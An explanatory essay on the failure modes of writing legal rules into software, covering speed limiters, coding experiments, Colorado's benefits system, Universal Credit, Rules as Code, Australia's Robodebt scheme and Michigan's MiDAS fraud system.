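# Failure modes of encoding legal rules directly into technical systems

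## What does it mean to write a legal rule into a technical system?

An embedded rule is a legal rule that a technical system applies by itself, by deciding a case, blocking an act or reporting it. Most legal rules depend on people instead. A legislature tells drivers or taxpayers what to do, most of them comply, and officials deal with the rest. Software and hardware have taken over part of the officials' work. Copy locks stop people duplicating films, filters screen what users upload to video sites, and welfare agencies run programs that work out who gets paid. Some people now propose building legal limits into AI chips and models in the same way.

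A speed limit can be enforced after a driver breaks it or by preventing the driver from breaking it. On an ordinary road, a driver can do 70 where the limit is 55 and may be fined afterward, which lawyers call *ex post* enforcement. A speed limiter set to 55 enforces the limit *ex ante*, before any violation, because the car won't go faster however hard the driver presses the pedal.

American states have begun to use both on the same drivers. Hurd (2026) reports in *States Are Forcing Speed-Limiter Devices on 'Super Speeders'* that several passed laws in 2025 requiring limiters for repeat offenders. In Illinois, two offences in a year are now enough to trigger the requirement, according to Miletich in *Pritzker signs plan requiring speed control devices for reckless drivers*. A bill being prepared in Michigan would add limiters to fines and licence suspensions and identify drivers partly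 from camera data, according to the Daily Press article *Tougher speeding law is in development* (2026).

When a driver speeds, people decide whether to impose a fine. A police officer may let the driver go, a prosecutor may drop the case, and a judge may hear that the passenger was bleeding and the hospital was two miles away. A speed limiter allows for such an emergency only if its designers anticipated it. But a fine comes too late to protect a pedestrian the driver has already hit.

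### Technology as a source of rules

In the 1990s, legal scholars took up the idea that technology can serve the function of law. Reidenberg (1998) argued in *Lex Informatica* that technical standards, system designs and even default settings impose rules on everyone who uses a computer network, so governments are not the only rule-makers there. Reidenberg wanted policymakers to understand those rules and use them deliberately. Kaminski (2023) also concludes from the article that the people who make such rules mostly work outside legal institutions, so anyone who writes law for technology has to deal with them.

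In the better-known version, Lawrence Lessig's *The Law of the Horse* (1999) describes four forces that constrain what people do. Law threatens punishment, as with the 55 mph speed limit, one of Lessig's examples. Social norms also rely on punishment after the fact, but a community can impose it without a government. Markets constrain through price. Architecture, meaning the physical world as people find it or have built it, constrains people at the moment they act, as a brick wall does when it blocks their way. Online, code plays the role of architecture, because software and hardware determine what a user can do.

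Lessig's more useful point for embedded rules is that law can work through the other three forces. A government that wants less smoking can ban it, tax cigarettes, pay for advertisements that make smoking shameful, or order manufacturers to cut the nicotine. Cutting the nicotine changes the product but not the smoker's legal duties. A law that requires speed limiters changes the car in the same way. Cohen (2023) later called the scheme "a simple, flat taxonomy", which is fair, since it includes little about how the forces differ in kind or who controls them. It also classes software as just another barrier, like a wall.

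### Why software is not a wall

Grimmelmann (2005), in *Regulation by Software*, disagreed with that last step. Software shares two properties with walls and speed bumps. It is automated, so once written it runs without further human decisions, whereas a court needs judges, lawyers and marshals for every case. It is also immediate, because it prevents the forbidden act instead of punishing it afterward. But software is also plastic, which makes it more like law than like a physical barrier. Programmers can build almost any rule they can describe precisely. Unlike a wall, which stops everyone, a virtual vending machine could be programmed to refuse a drink only to customers who had once shaken a different machine.

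Grimmelmann derives four consequences from these three properties, and the first concerns the difference between rules and standards. A rule fixes the answer in advance ("55 mph"), while a standard leaves it to judgment ("reasonable speed"). Software applies rules, because it has to allow or refuse an act at the moment someone attempts it, using only the facts that the programmer marked as relevant beforehand. Even a strict legal rule leaves some slack, because a person has to find the facts before applying it and may interpret them generously. A program has no separate fact-finding stage, so a programmer who regrets the result in a hard case can only change the rule for later ones.

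This holds for very complicated programs too. Grimmelmann's example is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Its programmers played worse chess than it did and could not explain its individual moves, but its program still fixed its reply to every position. "Rule" in this account therefore covers programs whose behaviour nobody can put into words, a much broader meaning than lawyers usually give the term.

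Software can also be opaque. A user sees that the program allowed one thing and refused another, but often cannot work out what rule it applied or who set that rule. When a web page fails to load, the cause may be the user's typing, the connection, the server or the page's owner. Some restrictions do not even look like decisions. Most streaming players of the time had no "save" button, usually because copyright holders preferred it that way, but many users may not have realized that anyone had chosen to leave it out. Systematic discrimination is hard to spot because each user sees only their own cases. As one reason for this opacity, Grimmelmann wrote that computers could not hold a conversation about their decisions, which is no longer true. His other requirement, that people must be able to check whether an explanation is true, still applies.

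The third consequence, that nobody can ignore a software rule, is less obvious and probably the most original part of the account. People often ignore law, and often sensibly. Whalers had several customs for deciding who owned a harpooned whale, which varied with the species, the place and the hunting gear, and courts stayed out of it unless somebody sued. A program assigns the whale at once, without any complaint, and if the result is wrong the parties must undo it. The programmer may never learn that they had to, because she can observe only that the program is applying its rule.

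Finally, software fails suddenly. Typing one equals sign instead of two has opened security holes in operating systems, and an attacker who takes control of a program gets all the power its owner had. Attackers can learn within milliseconds whether a trick has worked on a program, while it can take years of litigation to learn whether a legal loophole works. Courts are full of people whose job is to notice when a result makes no sense, but a program that has gone wrong carries on or crashes, and somebody outside it has to notice the problem.

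### Where the account predicts success and trouble

Grimmelmann turns the four consequences into a test. Software suits a task if the task needs no discretion, if opacity does little harm, if people will rarely need to work around the rule, and if a breakdown is tolerable. Online markets meet these conditions. Traders want clear rules about who has bought what at which price. When an eBay auction closed, the site gave the buyer and seller each other's email addresses and left them to arrange the shipping, so the software did not settle every detail of the sale. A crash did not damage the goods, and after a long outage eBay extended the auctions by a day.

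Digital locks, which control access to or copying of a work or device, do badly on the same test. Copyright law excuses some copying as "fair use", which is a standard. Users also have good reason to work together to break the lock, since one success can make a file available to everyone. Grimmelmann gave such systems "a yellow warning sign", which is milder than saying they must fail.

This prediction proves little by itself, because Grimmelmann already knew how both cases were going. By 2005 eBay had more than 100 million registered users and a Norwegian teenager had broken the copy protection on DVDs. The account is useful only if it also sorts cases that it was not built around, such as welfare systems or identity checks. It was also written about rules in general, including those that companies make for their own customers. Legal rules add a complication, because the program can implement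 the law incorrectly.

### Deciding, blocking and reporting

Embedded rules have three functions. Some decide entitlement, such as by calculating a benefit or cancelling a licence. Others block an act, as a speed limiter or copy lock does. A third group detects and reports violations. A speed camera, for example, records speeding without preventing it and sends the evidence to someone else. *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?* (Ződi and Bódig, 2025) sets out a similar scheme by the legal scholar Roger Brownsword, which distinguishes technology that assists human enforcers, machines that make rule-based decisions, and "technological management", which removes the option of breaking the rule. One system can combine functions. An upload filter detects a match and then blocks the video, and a smart contract is a program that both decides whether coded conditions are met and pays out if they are.

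The consequences of a mistake depend on whether the system reports, decides or blocks. A false positive is a lawful act or entitled person that the system treats as unlawful or unentitled, and a false negative is an unlawful act or unentitled person that it lets through. When a reporting system produces a false positive, a human may still catch it before anything happens to the person. When a deciding system produces one, the person goes without money or a licence until the decision changes, but at least has a decision to appeal against. A mistaken block may leave no trace, because the lawful act never took place and nobody counts the acts a system prevents.

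### The case for embedding, and whether code will displace law

Writing a rule into software has real advantages. Once the program exists, one more case costs almost nothing; Grimmelmann estimated that a $1,000 computer could carry out a hundred million billion operations in its working life. Software is consistent, giving the same result for the same inputs whoever the applicant is, while a clerk's decisions may vary with fatigue. Software is also hard to bribe or charm, so a driver who might try either with a police officer can't do so with a speed limiter. But the opportunity for corruption moves to the people who write, install and maintain the system, who are fewer but influence every case.

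Cheap enforcement has a drawback. Wagner (2004), in *On Software Regulation*, points out that a regulator who uses software has little reason to weigh the expense of enforcement. A prosecutor with a limited budget must decide whether a trivial breach is worth pursuing, while a program can pursue every one. Wagner also finds that software lacks law's "safety valves", such as the third parties whose involvement moderates extreme arrangements. But in Wagner's view, cutting back law does not necessarily leave people freer, because those who lose a legal right will often build a technical barrier in its place. Because law and code adjust to each other, policymakers who consider only one will misjudge the result.

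Some theorists expect code to replace law entirely, and William Lucy has written of the "death of law". Lucy describes law as treating people as abstract equals, judging them by general standards and accepting a limited set of excuses, and technological management does none of this. Brownsword adds that a person who cannot break a rule is no longer following one, and has only to consider what is possible and what is impossible.

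Ződi and Bódig reply that the rule still guides people, but different ones. They use Brownsword's example of a golf club that used to penalise players for driving carts off the path and then bought carts that cannot leave it. The rule now guides whoever sets up the carts instead of the players, and that person can still disobey it. Modern states have also long imposed detailed technical duties, such as fitting a building with a fire alarm of a given specification, alongside broad ones, such as the duty not to injure others by carelessness. Embedded rules extend the tradition of detailed duties. On this view, they spread because voters keep demanding regulation while governments struggle to pay for enforcing it, and technical progress alone would not explain the trend.

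The reply seems right about law as a whole, but it is less reassuring for the individual player or driver. A duty on the manufacturer helps a driver with a faulty limiter only if the driver can find out about the fault and make someone act on it. Ződi and Bódig partly concede this, saying that where people cannot break a rule, there are fewer disputes and courts lose some of their power to develop the law. They warn of "regulatory drift", in which companies keep extending technical control and public regulators lack the expertise to resist. They also say that their argument works only as long as some person or body is responsible for what the system does to people.

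### Four ways for an embedded rule to fail

Of the failure modes, rigidity follows most directly from Grimmelmann's account. A system is rigid when it gives the coded answer even though the law would allow a different one, as with the driver with the bleeding passenger. This happens either because the decisive fact is not among the system's inputs or because the law calls for judgment that the code leaves out.

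Error correction is how a wrong result is noticed, reversed and kept from recurring. Any of these steps can be weak. People may not know that a program's decision about them was wrong, or they may have nobody to complain to. An appeals office may correct each case that reaches it while the faulty program keeps producing new errors.

Function creep is the use of a system for purposes beyond those that justified it. If a speed limiter tracks a car's position to look up the local limit, the police, an insurer or a suspicious spouse could use the same data to find out where the car has been. Grimmelmann does not discuss this failure, but plasticity and low running costs both make it easier, since a new use may need only a few more lines of code.

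Circumvention means getting round a technical control by breaking it, avoiding it or disguising the act. A driver might cut the limiter's wires, borrow a car that has no limiter, or feed the device a false position so that a side street registers as a motorway. Fixing one failure can make another worse. An emergency override would make the limiter less rigid but would also give every driver a way round it.

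## What is lost when a statute is turned into code?

Before a system can apply a legal rule, somebody has to write the rule as a program. Programmers can do this in very different ways even for a speed limit, which seems to require only comparing the car's speed with the limit and issuing a ticket if the speed is higher. In 2013 Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues presented an experiment in which 52 programmers wrote programs to enforce speed limits on the same drive. The number of tickets issued varied widely from program to program.

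### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

The speeds came from the on-board computer of a Toyota Prius on an hour-long commute, and the speed limits came from a second file. The programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). They worked separately and had two weeks.

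The researchers gave three groups of programmers different instructions. The first group had to implement the letter of the law, and the second its intent, which left room to tolerate minor infractions. The third received a detailed written specification, which a computer scientist and an attorney had checked for accuracy and which the researchers also explained aloud.

The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?* reports that some speeding-ticket programs issued no tickets, while others issued one for every sensor reading above the limit. If a sensor took one reading a second, ten minutes of mild speeding would result in 600 tickets under the strictest program and none under the most lenient.

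Some of that gap presumably came from the different instructions, so the extremes don't measure how far programmers with an identical brief would disagree. The students also had no legal training. Still, they had exact data and about the simplest law available, and all but one told the researchers they would not want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, according to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013). The exception was willing only if she could add a secret exemption for herself.

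### Five decisions between the statute and the program

Encoding a statute first requires choosing an interpretation of its text. In New South Wales, the law on counting votes was ambiguous about which transfer of votes was the "last" when several candidates won seats at the same count. The official specification described one method in its prose and another in its pseudocode, an outline of the program in near-English. The software followed the defective reading, which changed the result of a council election. The software had passed a certification review that missed the problem.

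*One Vote, Several Parliaments* (2026), which recounts that case, finds a similar gap in Italy's electoral law, whose text does not determine which calculation should distribute the proportional seats in parliament. Using data from the 2022 general election, the study traces each affected seat to a named person. Whoever writes the counting program therefore helps choose who sits in parliament, probably without noticing.

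Programmers also have to fill gaps in the law that human enforcers did not. A police officer with a speed gun takes a reading and writes a ticket. When a sensor measures speed continuously, someone must decide whether every reading over the limit is a separate offence or one stretch of speeding counts once, and whether a new offence begins if the driver dips below the limit for two seconds and then speeds again. The programmers in Shay and colleagues' study had to answer these questions themselves, and only those given the written specification had a document that a lawyer had reviewed.

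Turning a traffic law into code requires someone to set the threshold for a violation. Most police officers let drivers exceed the limit by 5 or 10 mph before they consider a ticket. Some tolerance is also fair to drivers, since a Prius with its cruise control set to the limit still exceeded it on hills. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) reports that red-light cameras often allow a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. These allowances change the law slightly. If a program ignores anything under 60 mph in a 55 mph zone, the limit is 60 in practice, and the person who chose that number may be an engineer at a camera company. Nobody reviews that choice or a police officer's private tolerance, but the officer's tolerance affects only that officer's stops, while the programmed one applies to every car that passes.

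Data fields can exclude people before the program considers their case. In 2005, Florida required anyone seeking public assistance to apply online and choose their status from a menu. The menu had no option for a relative applying on a child's behalf, although state law entitled such relatives to apply, and staff could not overrule the form. New York's food stamp menu also left out an eligible group, the "battered qualifying alien", an immigration category for some victims of abuse. Excluded applicants in both places received no refusal that they could appeal. Citron reports in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that it took lawsuits to correct both menus. Florida settled and agreed to change its form, and a federal court ordered New York City's agencies to fix theirs.

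Designers decide how much discretion to leave out. Suppose a doctor bills Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, for twelve services when the policy normally covers ten. Some systems pay for ten without checking whether exceptional circumstances justify the other two. The doctor then has to notice the shortfall and ask a person to review the decision.

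Encoding a statute does not have to remove discretion. Florida's rules allowed some people to receive cash assistance beyond the usual time limit if they faced "hardship". Its system left that question to a caseworker, who interviewed the applicant by telephone and typed in the answer. But each human judgment costs money, and that cost affects which policies governments adopt. In Massachusetts, according to a legal aid worker whom Citron cites, technology specialists talked officials out of benefits policies that would have been hard or expensive to automate. A policy dropped this way is lost before there is any code to compare with the law.

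### Lawyers disagree too

In *Encoding legislation*, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2024) gave legally trained participants two weeks to turn the same provisions of Australia's Copyright Act 1968 into executable code. Manual and automated checks on how participants used the programming language made their versions more alike. Despite their training, participants still disagreed about what the Act meant, and these disagreements needed legal review as well as technical checking. Some difficulties could not be resolved in advance because they depended on facts that would emerge only in a particular case.

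Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024) report in *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* that encoders used to treat turning a statute into code as literal translation, and that researchers have only recently begun to question whether that works. They conclude that such a project needs, at a minimum, expertise in the relevant area of law, in statutory interpretation and in programming. That seems right, though similarity between coders' work is a weak test of success, because three lawyers who follow the same conventions can make the same mistake.

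### Colorado's nine hundred wrong rules

In Colorado, people lost food and medical care because benefits rules were coded incorrectly. The state launched the Colorado Benefits Management System (CBMS) in 2004 to handle Medicaid, food stamps and other programmes. Citron found that programmers wrote more than 900 incorrect rules into it between September 2004 and April 2007. The evidence is unusually good because it comes largely from the state's own notes on corrections to the software. The count therefore leaves out any wrong rule that nobody had yet found.

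One rule in the Colorado Benefits Management System (CBMS) denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that neither federal nor state law authorised. Another denied it to pregnant women for not being "in an approved facility". CBMS cut off food stamps to people with past drug problems, which Colorado law did not permit, and did not count phone bills as a household expense. It also wrongly approved food stamps for college students who worked fewer than the twenty hours a week that federal law required.

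Most of Citron's Colorado examples contradict a specific statute or regulation, whereas the speed-limit programmers had to settle questions that the law left open. A lawyer who compared the Colorado code with the law line by line could have caught these errors.

CBMS made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations in this period, and one newspaper reported up to 11,000 errors a month. A 2006 state audit found at least one error in 72% of the food stamp applications and 41% of the Medicaid cases it sampled. Some of those errors may have come from staff entering data incorrectly rather than from badly coded rules.

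The system only made recommendations, and county workers reviewed them before issuing the final decision, but this didn't help much. Some workers clearly knew that particular results were wrong, because they typed in fictitious data to make the program produce the right ones. That helped those applicants, but it left false information in the records and the rule unchanged for everyone else. The *Denver Post* reported in May 2005 on the trouble that cancer patients were having, but the correction to the income rule didn't come until March 2007.

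Citron argues that the programmers were making new rules without legal authority. An American agency usually has to publish a proposal and take comments before it adopts a rule that affects many people. Colorado's programmers changed the rules for everyone in the state, and neither the public nor the courts could read what they had written. Citron accepts that caseworkers have always made some policy informally, especially where official policy is ambiguous or contradicts itself. But a caseworker who misreads the rules on cancer patients affects only her own cases.

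A lawsuit filed in 2004 led within months to an injunction requiring timely decisions, clearer notices and an emergency process for people who had lost benefits, according to the National Center for Law and Economic Justice (NCLEJ), which worked on the case. In 2008 the state repaid the federal government $9.4 million for errors in food stamp processing (Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality, 2026).

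The system remained in use, and Colorado Center on Law and Policy's *Reform the CBMS* (2025) still linked its programming to wrongful terminations of Medicaid, saying it had failed to recognise documents people had submitted. The Center is an advocacy group that sued over the original launch, so it isn't a neutral observer. But in 2026 the Colorado General Assembly also called for replacing the existing technology with separate modules built on open standards, with the state keeping control over their direction.

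### When the code follows the law: Universal Credit

Checking the code against the law would not have caught a well-known fault in Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. The system adds up the wages a claimant receives in each monthly "assessment period". It ignores earnings up to an allowance, then reduces the benefit by a fixed percentage (the taper) of the rest.

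A claimant who earns £1,000 a month, with an allowance of £400 and a taper of 55%, normally has a monthly deduction of 55% of £600, or £330. If payday falls on a Sunday at the end of the month, the employer may pay on the Friday instead. If a new assessment period begins on that Sunday, two wage payments land in the old period and none in the new one. The deduction for the old period is then 55% of £1,600, or £880.

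| | First period | Second period | Total deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One payday in each period | £330 | £330 | £660 |
| Both paydays in the first period | £880 | £0 | £880 |

The claimant has earned the same amount but loses an extra £220, which is 55% of the second month's unused allowance. She also has to budget for an income that swings sharply from one month to the next. Someone looking at her two payslips would see that they covered two months' work, but the program's calculation depends on the date of payment.

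Four single mothers challenged this in *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Johnson*, which the Court of Appeal of England and Wales decided in 2020. A lower court had held that the department was misreading its own regulations. The Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that the regulations did require this calculation, so the software was applying them correctly. But it found that the minister had acted irrationally, and therefore unlawfully, by refusing to fix the problem for claimants in this position. The department had defended its approach partly by arguing that exceptions were difficult to make in an automated system.

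Two courts disagreed about whether the code matched the law, but the claimants won in both. The harm came from using the date of payment as the data field instead of the month in which the claimant earned the money. In this case, that choice was in the regulations as well as the program.

### Drafting the law and the code together

Supporters of "Rules as Code" think governments should not wait until a law has passed to translate it into code. Diver says in *The impact of code-driven legal technologies* that the idea has no settled definition, but quotes a common one, which is drafting rules in languages that computers can read and use. In the more ambitious version, officials draft the legal text and the code at the same time and let each influence the other.

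This is a good reply to much of the evidence above, because whoever finds an ambiguity while coding a law should be able to change the law. A drafter who tried to code a speeding statute would have to ask whether continuous speeding is one offence or hundreds, and the legislature could then settle the question openly. An official version of the code would also save each agency and company from having to interpret the law again. Pasquale (2019) points out in *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines* that the lawyers and engineers behind the American tax program TurboTax currently have to interpret tax law as they translate it into code. The legal scholar Harry Surden told the 2013 conference that the US tax authority accepts those judgments more or less without question.

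France's tax code runs to about 3,500 pages, and the tax authority calculates bills with a program in a language it has used since 1990. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes how researchers have been working with the authority to rebuild the system. They worked out exactly what the old language meant, wrote new tools for it and hope eventually to prove that the program implements the tax laws correctly. But a proof can only compare the program with a formal statement of the law, and people still have to decide whether that statement matches the French text.

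That decision is hard even with tools designed for it. *Catala* (2021), which introduced a programming language for legislation, included a small study in which students read legal code and answered questions, including whether they could certify that the code did exactly what the law required "and nothing more". The researchers believed that basic training and familiarity with the law in question could give lawyers enough confidence to do so. That hope is reasonable, but official code would then depend on a skill that few lawyers have yet.

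Joint drafting will not expose every flaw either. *Le Nozze di Giustizia* (2024) examines European traffic regulations whose numerical provisions have strange mathematical consequences, and argues that some of these could have gone unnoticed even if legislators had written the law in pseudocode. Coding reveals ambiguity because the programmer has to choose an interpretation, but a precise rule with absurd results can be coded without making such a choice. The Universal Credit calculation is easy to code, and joint drafting would have revealed the problem only if somebody had thought to test the case of a claimant with an early payday.

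Pasquale and Diver make the more basic objection that code removes ambiguity, which law sometimes needs. A word such as "hardship" lets a claimant argue that her situation counts, even if no drafter imagined it, and lets a court agree. Diver worries that treating such words as defects leaves citizens with no part in deciding what the rules they receive should mean.

Matthew Waddington, a legislative drafter, defends a narrower version of Rules as Code that largely avoids this objection. In passages that Diver quotes, Waddington says it should mark up legislation in a form that anyone can use and trace back to the text, without adding assumptions about procedure, and that it "is not really about automating legal decisions". For instance, the code might record that a claimant must either meet two conditions or show hardship, and leave a person to decide what hardship means.

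This seems the most defensible form of the idea, though the government saves less on staff if people still make the judgments. Drafters also cannot control what happens to the marked-up law afterward. An agency could fill in the open terms with its own thresholds and automate the result. Diver notes that people may treat a benefits calculator's answer as legally accurate when it is not.

Other proposals go much further than Waddington's. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) envisages AI agents that check coded law each time they act. A change to a provision would then change what every agent bound by it must do. Correct updates would spread quickly, which would be very useful, but coding errors would spread just as quickly.

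### Language models as rule coders

Language models could do much of this translation. *From Law to Gherkin* (Hassani, Sabetzadeh and Amyot, 2025) studied the quality of specifications that models wrote from food-safety regulations in Gherkin, a structured format developers use to describe how software should behave in a given situation. Some American states have applied AI to benefits, and *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues) quotes one agency's claim that its AI system had "taught itself" all the state's eligibility rules.

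Measuring the error rate for benefits decisions would require a set of realistic applicants for whom lawyers had already agreed on the right answers, including many unusual cases, such as a student who works fifteen hours a week. A well-written specification or an agency's assurance is no substitute for this test. The test should count false positives and false negatives separately, because a low overall error rate could hide a rule that wrongly refuses every cancer patient. It should also include human programmers doing the same task, because a model could make mistakes and still improve on what happened in Colorado.

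A model still has to make the same five decisions as a human programmer, and it can make them so quickly that nobody notices them. But its speed could also help. An agency could have several models encode the same statute separately, then run the programs on the same applicants and send every disagreement to a lawyer. Disagreements among the 52 speeding programs would have been useful in this way because they showed what the law left unspecified. The method would miss any misreading that all the models shared, so somebody would still have to check a sample of the cases where the programs agreed.

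## What happened when code decided welfare eligibility and debts?

Between 2015 and 2019, under a scheme known as Robodebt, the Australian government claimed at least A$1.763 billion in welfare debts that had no legal basis from about 433,000 people. It collected about A$751 million of this from 381,000 of them. These totals come from the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), which approved compensation for people affected by the scheme. The scheme's software compared tax records with the income that people on benefits had declared, and it treated a mismatch as a debt unless they could explain it. The law based benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the software often used an average.

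### How an average became a debt

Australian employers tell the tax office how much they paid each worker over a period, often the whole financial year. People on benefits declare their income to the welfare department every fortnight. The department had compared these records for years before Robodebt, according to the overview by the Royal Commission into the scheme, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times as *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). Each year the department picked out about 20,000 files with large discrepancies and strong signs of overpayment. A compliance officer then read each file, contacted the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to provide more detailed pay information.

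Under Robodebt, the department instead sent people a letter telling them to explain the discrepancy online. If they did not reply or could not explain it, the system divided the employer's total evenly among the fortnights in the period. Wherever this average exceeded what a person could earn before losing benefit, the system recorded an overpayment. The department also added a 10% penalty to many debts.

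Suppose a woman earns A$1,500 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and earns nothing for the next 13. While out of work, she claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100. Because she has no income, she correctly receives the full A$500 each fortnight.

Her employer reports A$19,500 for the year, which the system averages over 26 fortnights to get A$750. That is A$650 above the threshold, so the system calculates that her benefit should have been A$325 lower.

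| Each fortnight out of work | Using actual income | Using averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income | A$0 | A$750 |
| Benefit due | A$500 | A$175 |
| Benefit paid | A$500 | A$500 |
| Overpayment | A$0 | A$325 |
| Total over 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$4,225 |

She now has a debt of A$4,225, although she declared everything correctly. If her employer had given the dates she worked, the system would have assigned all her pay to those fortnights and found no debt. But employers only had to give the financial year.

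Averaging works for people whose pay hardly varies, but few people on benefits had such steady pay. Austaxpolicy, an Australian policy blog, analysed government data on recipients with earnings and found that only about 5% of those on Newstart, then the main unemployment benefit, had stable incomes over a financial year. The figure was below 3% for people on youth payments and between 5% and 10% for those on parenting payments. Robodebt's calculation also contradicted the Australian statute, whereas Universal Credit's, though awkward, followed its regulations.

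### Making people disprove the debt

Before Robodebt, an officer had to gather evidence that a person owed money. Under Robodebt, people had to prove they did not, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier. The department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Missing payslips could be hard to replace because some employers had gone out of business, and some people did not want a former boss to learn they had been on benefits.

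Many people never saw the letter because the department used old postal addresses and online accounts they no longer checked. Staff had left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people to respond online. In trials in 2015, only about 40% of people made contact, so the department could have predicted that averaging would decide most cases. By late January 2017, it had used averages to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

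Replying didn't always help. The letter asked people to confirm their earnings for the period, and many did because the figure was right. Nobody warned them that the system would then spread that amount across fortnights when they had not worked.

In September 2016, the department went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week. It was challenging as many people each week as its officers had previously reviewed in a year. The Royal Commission thought those earlier reviews had probably already found most of the money owed for the years in question. With automation, the department no longer had to choose its strongest cases. Automation also failed to save the expected labour, because the online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary staff to handle enquiries.

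### Why Robodebt lasted four years

Robodebt's main problem came from what officials asked for, not from a programming error. In late 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers warned that averaging income might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and said that no new legislation was necessary. The programmers built roughly what officials wanted, so comparing the program with its specification would not have exposed the problem.

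People could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and some of its members ruled that an average could not by itself prove a debt. The department complied in those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. It chose not to appeal to a higher level of the tribunal, which might have settled the question. The tribunal did not publish these first-level decisions, so someone with an identical debt was unlikely to know about them.

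Other checks failed too. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded in a 2017 report that the system raised accurate debts based on the information available. Ministers then cited the report against their critics. In August 2018 an outside law firm produced draft advice that averaging was not permissible, but nobody finalised it or acted on it.

Two people brought cases in the Federal Court in 2019. In the first, the department recalculated the applicant's debt as zero, hoping to end the case before the court could rule on averaging. The government's most senior legal adviser then confirmed that averages could not establish a debt without further evidence. In the second case, the government agreed to a court declaration that said the same. In November 2019, it announced that it would stop raising debts from averages alone.

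The government later refunded the money it had collected and cancelled the remaining debts. In 2021 it settled a class action for a further A$112 million. Documents that came out through the Royal Commission then supported allegations that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was. Those allegations never went to trial, but they helped claimants reopen the settlement.

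In June 2026 the Federal Court of Australia approved another A$475 million in compensation, plus up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs. The new settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt contributed to the death. About 125,000 people have registered for a share, according to Garbutt-Young in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. The court expects the last payments in July 2028.

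The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. In its 2015 budget, the government had predicted that the package that included Robodebt would save A$1.7 billion over five years.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the tribunal's replacement publish important first-level decisions on social security. It also said independent experts should be able to examine the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions. The Australian Government accepted, at least in principle, all the recommendations it counted.

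### MiDAS: how silence became fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS, which decided that people owed money and that they had lied. It made automatic findings of fraud from October 2013 to August 2015. A 2020 ruling in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how the system worked.

MiDAS compared the wages employers reported with the benefits people claimed, and sent a questionnaire to anyone whose records showed a discrepancy. People who used the online system had 10 days to reply, and those who used paper had 14. If they missed the deadline, MiDAS recorded that they had knowingly misled the agency. Certain multiple-choice answers also produced a finding of fraud, even when the person said elsewhere on the form that the mistake was unintentional.

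The system then billed people for the overpayment plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. People had 30 days to appeal. After that, the system added interest and intercepted tax refunds, and the agency could take money from their wages.

Fraud depends on what a person knew and intended, which MiDAS could not determine. It followed "logic trees", or sets of branching questions with fixed outcomes. These replaced the legal question with facts a program could check, such as whether a person had returned a form on time. The agency's new questionnaire didn't warn people that failing to reply would lead to a finding of fraud.

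Patti Jo Cahoo stopped receiving benefits in June 2013. Almost a year later, the agency posted a questionnaire to her online account. She did not respond, and later admitted that she had stopped reading the agency's messages because she was no longer claiming. In May 2015, MiDAS generated a bill for US$7,095 in benefits and a US$28,380 penalty. A staff member had opened her case, and the evidence did not establish how much of the later process was automatic. But staff who decided cases themselves used the same logic trees, so even if a person was involved, they may not have considered whether she had intended to deceive.

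Michigan received better advice from its consultant, CSG, which suggested that MiDAS only recommend decisions and that an examiner review them. But CSG also wanted the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought the punishment too harsh. In hindsight, that reluctance seems to have been one of the agency's better safeguards.

### How often was MiDAS wrong?

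Michigan's unemployment agency found no fraud in 20,965 of the 22,427 cases in an early review, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). That review is the source of the 93% error rate usually cited for MiDAS. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the fuller results.

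| Cases that nobody had appealed | Number | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Decided by computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Flagged by computer, then sent to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

In total, the agency reversed roughly 44,000 of 62,784 fraud findings, or about 70%. In most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud, so a reversal did not necessarily mean they owed nothing. Because the fraud penalty can be four times the debt, an honest US$1,000 mistake wrongly treated as fraud could become a US$5,000 bill.

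MiDAS also had an averaging problem. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reported in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) that, in an interim review of cases in which staff had played some part, 72% of the reversals involved wages the agency had averaged over a whole quarter. Someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March could appear to have earned wages while unemployed. Michigan and Australia probably both averaged wages because employers reported pay over long periods, while benefits depended on much shorter ones.

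Appeals corrected few of these mistakes. People had resolved another 4,955 fraud cases through appeals, only about 7% of all the cases. Some people never received the notices, and others learned of them after the deadline had passed.

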